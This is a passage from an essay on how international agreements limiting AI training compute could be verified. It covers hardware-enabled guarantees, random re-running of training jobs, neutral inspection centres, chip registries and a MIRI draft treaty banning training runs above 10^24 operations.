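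Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the job its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart also favor the much simpler idea of limiting the data links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and very slow external ones, which would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow to train a large model with other groups.

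To check records of training runs, a data centre logs every job, and inspectors pick a few pieces at random and run them again. If 1 percent of the pieces are false and the inspectors re-run 300, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Inspectors also have to add up the declared work and show that the chips had too little time left for a banned training run. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with this step. The same calculation can give slightly different results when an inspector repeats it, and a cheater could design data to fool a partial check.

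Re-running a job would normally expose the model, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected. The developer's chips first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer later brings the data to the neutral centre, where a program checks it against the code, runs the agreed tests and reports only the result. The program would do the same job as the sensor at the Soviet factory gate, but both countries would have to trust the building and everything in it, which may be harder than trusting one sensor.

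Some verification already works between organisations that aren't trying to cheat. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. It used a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (summer 2026) described two further projects. Amodo was building a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of H200 chips, and the start-up Lucid Computing had a government-funded team attacking its test system. Both companies benefit if the field looks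 promising, though Lucid's attackers publish their failures as well as their successes.

#### How many years?

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that inspectors could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic, including that developers could spread a training run across many small data centres without losing much efficiency. They thought regulating AI in weapons would be difficult even after those five years. In April 2026, Harack, writing alone, estimated that a robust verification system was "a few years" away.

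These estimates count from the start of a serious effort, which had hardly begun by August 2026. That month IFP counted, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification, and said none of the technologies was mature. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had just asked the US government to support an international effort to develop verification tools. IFP recommends building a complete verifiable data centre and holding a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. It says an agreement signed now would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres.

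None of the technical methods can find an undeclared data centre. IFP leaves that job to intelligence agencies, which could use satellite images, spies and records of chip sales. This approach is old, but it is unclear how well it would work here. AI data centres are large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to find, but a country that expected inspectors could build many small ones instead.

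Better verification tools are useful only to governments that want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes this point about nuclear talks, where both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it. Better tools can also make governments somewhat more willing to negotiate, because an official who believes cheating would go unnoticed has a good reason not to consider a deal.

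### A proposed treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every country, and the halt could last for decades. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

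The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free. The ban is strict, since the authors estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At half its peak speed an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take

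10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years, to reach the banned scale. A secret cluster of 7,000 would take about 40 hours. That is only 1 percent of the restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies are in China, which is why the treaty requires governments to find existing chips and not just register new ones.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into better training methods. The authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a run at the treaty's limit would produce a model as good as one that takes

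3^5 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26

operations today. At the sixfold rate in the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues, it would match a run of nearly 10^28. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. To enforce the research ban, governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Such a ban would be very hard to check, because a good idea needs no data centre.

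The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks through inspections and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It argues that racing to superintelligence is worse, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty. A reader who puts the risk much lower, or who thinks a few years of safety work would be enough, has little reason to accept a halt of this length.

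The treaty would also leave the chips in existence so that people could keep using today's AI. The paper acknowledges that a country that withdrew could therefore start training almost at once. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *λ* would be high, and the other countries would need very good detection to deter cheating. Destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but would cost much more. The paper accepts that no government is ready to sign, and suggests starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible.

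### More years, and more chips to find

If AGI arrives in 2028, negotiators will have to rely on registries, visits, whistleblowers and spies. By 2032 they could also have tools to check what a data centre is computing, if serious work starts by 2027. The nuclear precedent supports an early start. In 1959, four years before the test ban, the Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, which developed ways to detect nuclear explosions. A smaller gap between the US and China would also make a limit on computing power less like the nuclear arms freeze that Moscow refused in 1964.

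But each year also adds chips that inspectors would have to find. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a registry that missed 1 percent of it in 2032 would miss 64 times as much as one that missed 1 percent in 2026. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, each hidden computation would contribute about 700 times as much to training in 2032 as in 2026. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they see what superintelligence could do for them.

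The steps that become harder with time are also the ones that are nearly ready. Avellar argues that location checks would already help the United States enforce its export controls, so Washington has a reason to introduce them even without an agreement. Part of the obstacle is that the bureau that enforces the controls has a small budget and outdated technology. China is unlikely to welcome American checks on chips it has bought, and might later see the same method as a tool for enforcing export controls rather than a neutral safeguard.

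A joint registry that started in 2027 could record nearly every new Nvidia chip as it left TSMC, though it would still have to trace chips already smuggled into China. A registry that started in 2032 might also need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories, which would have manufacturing secrets to protect.
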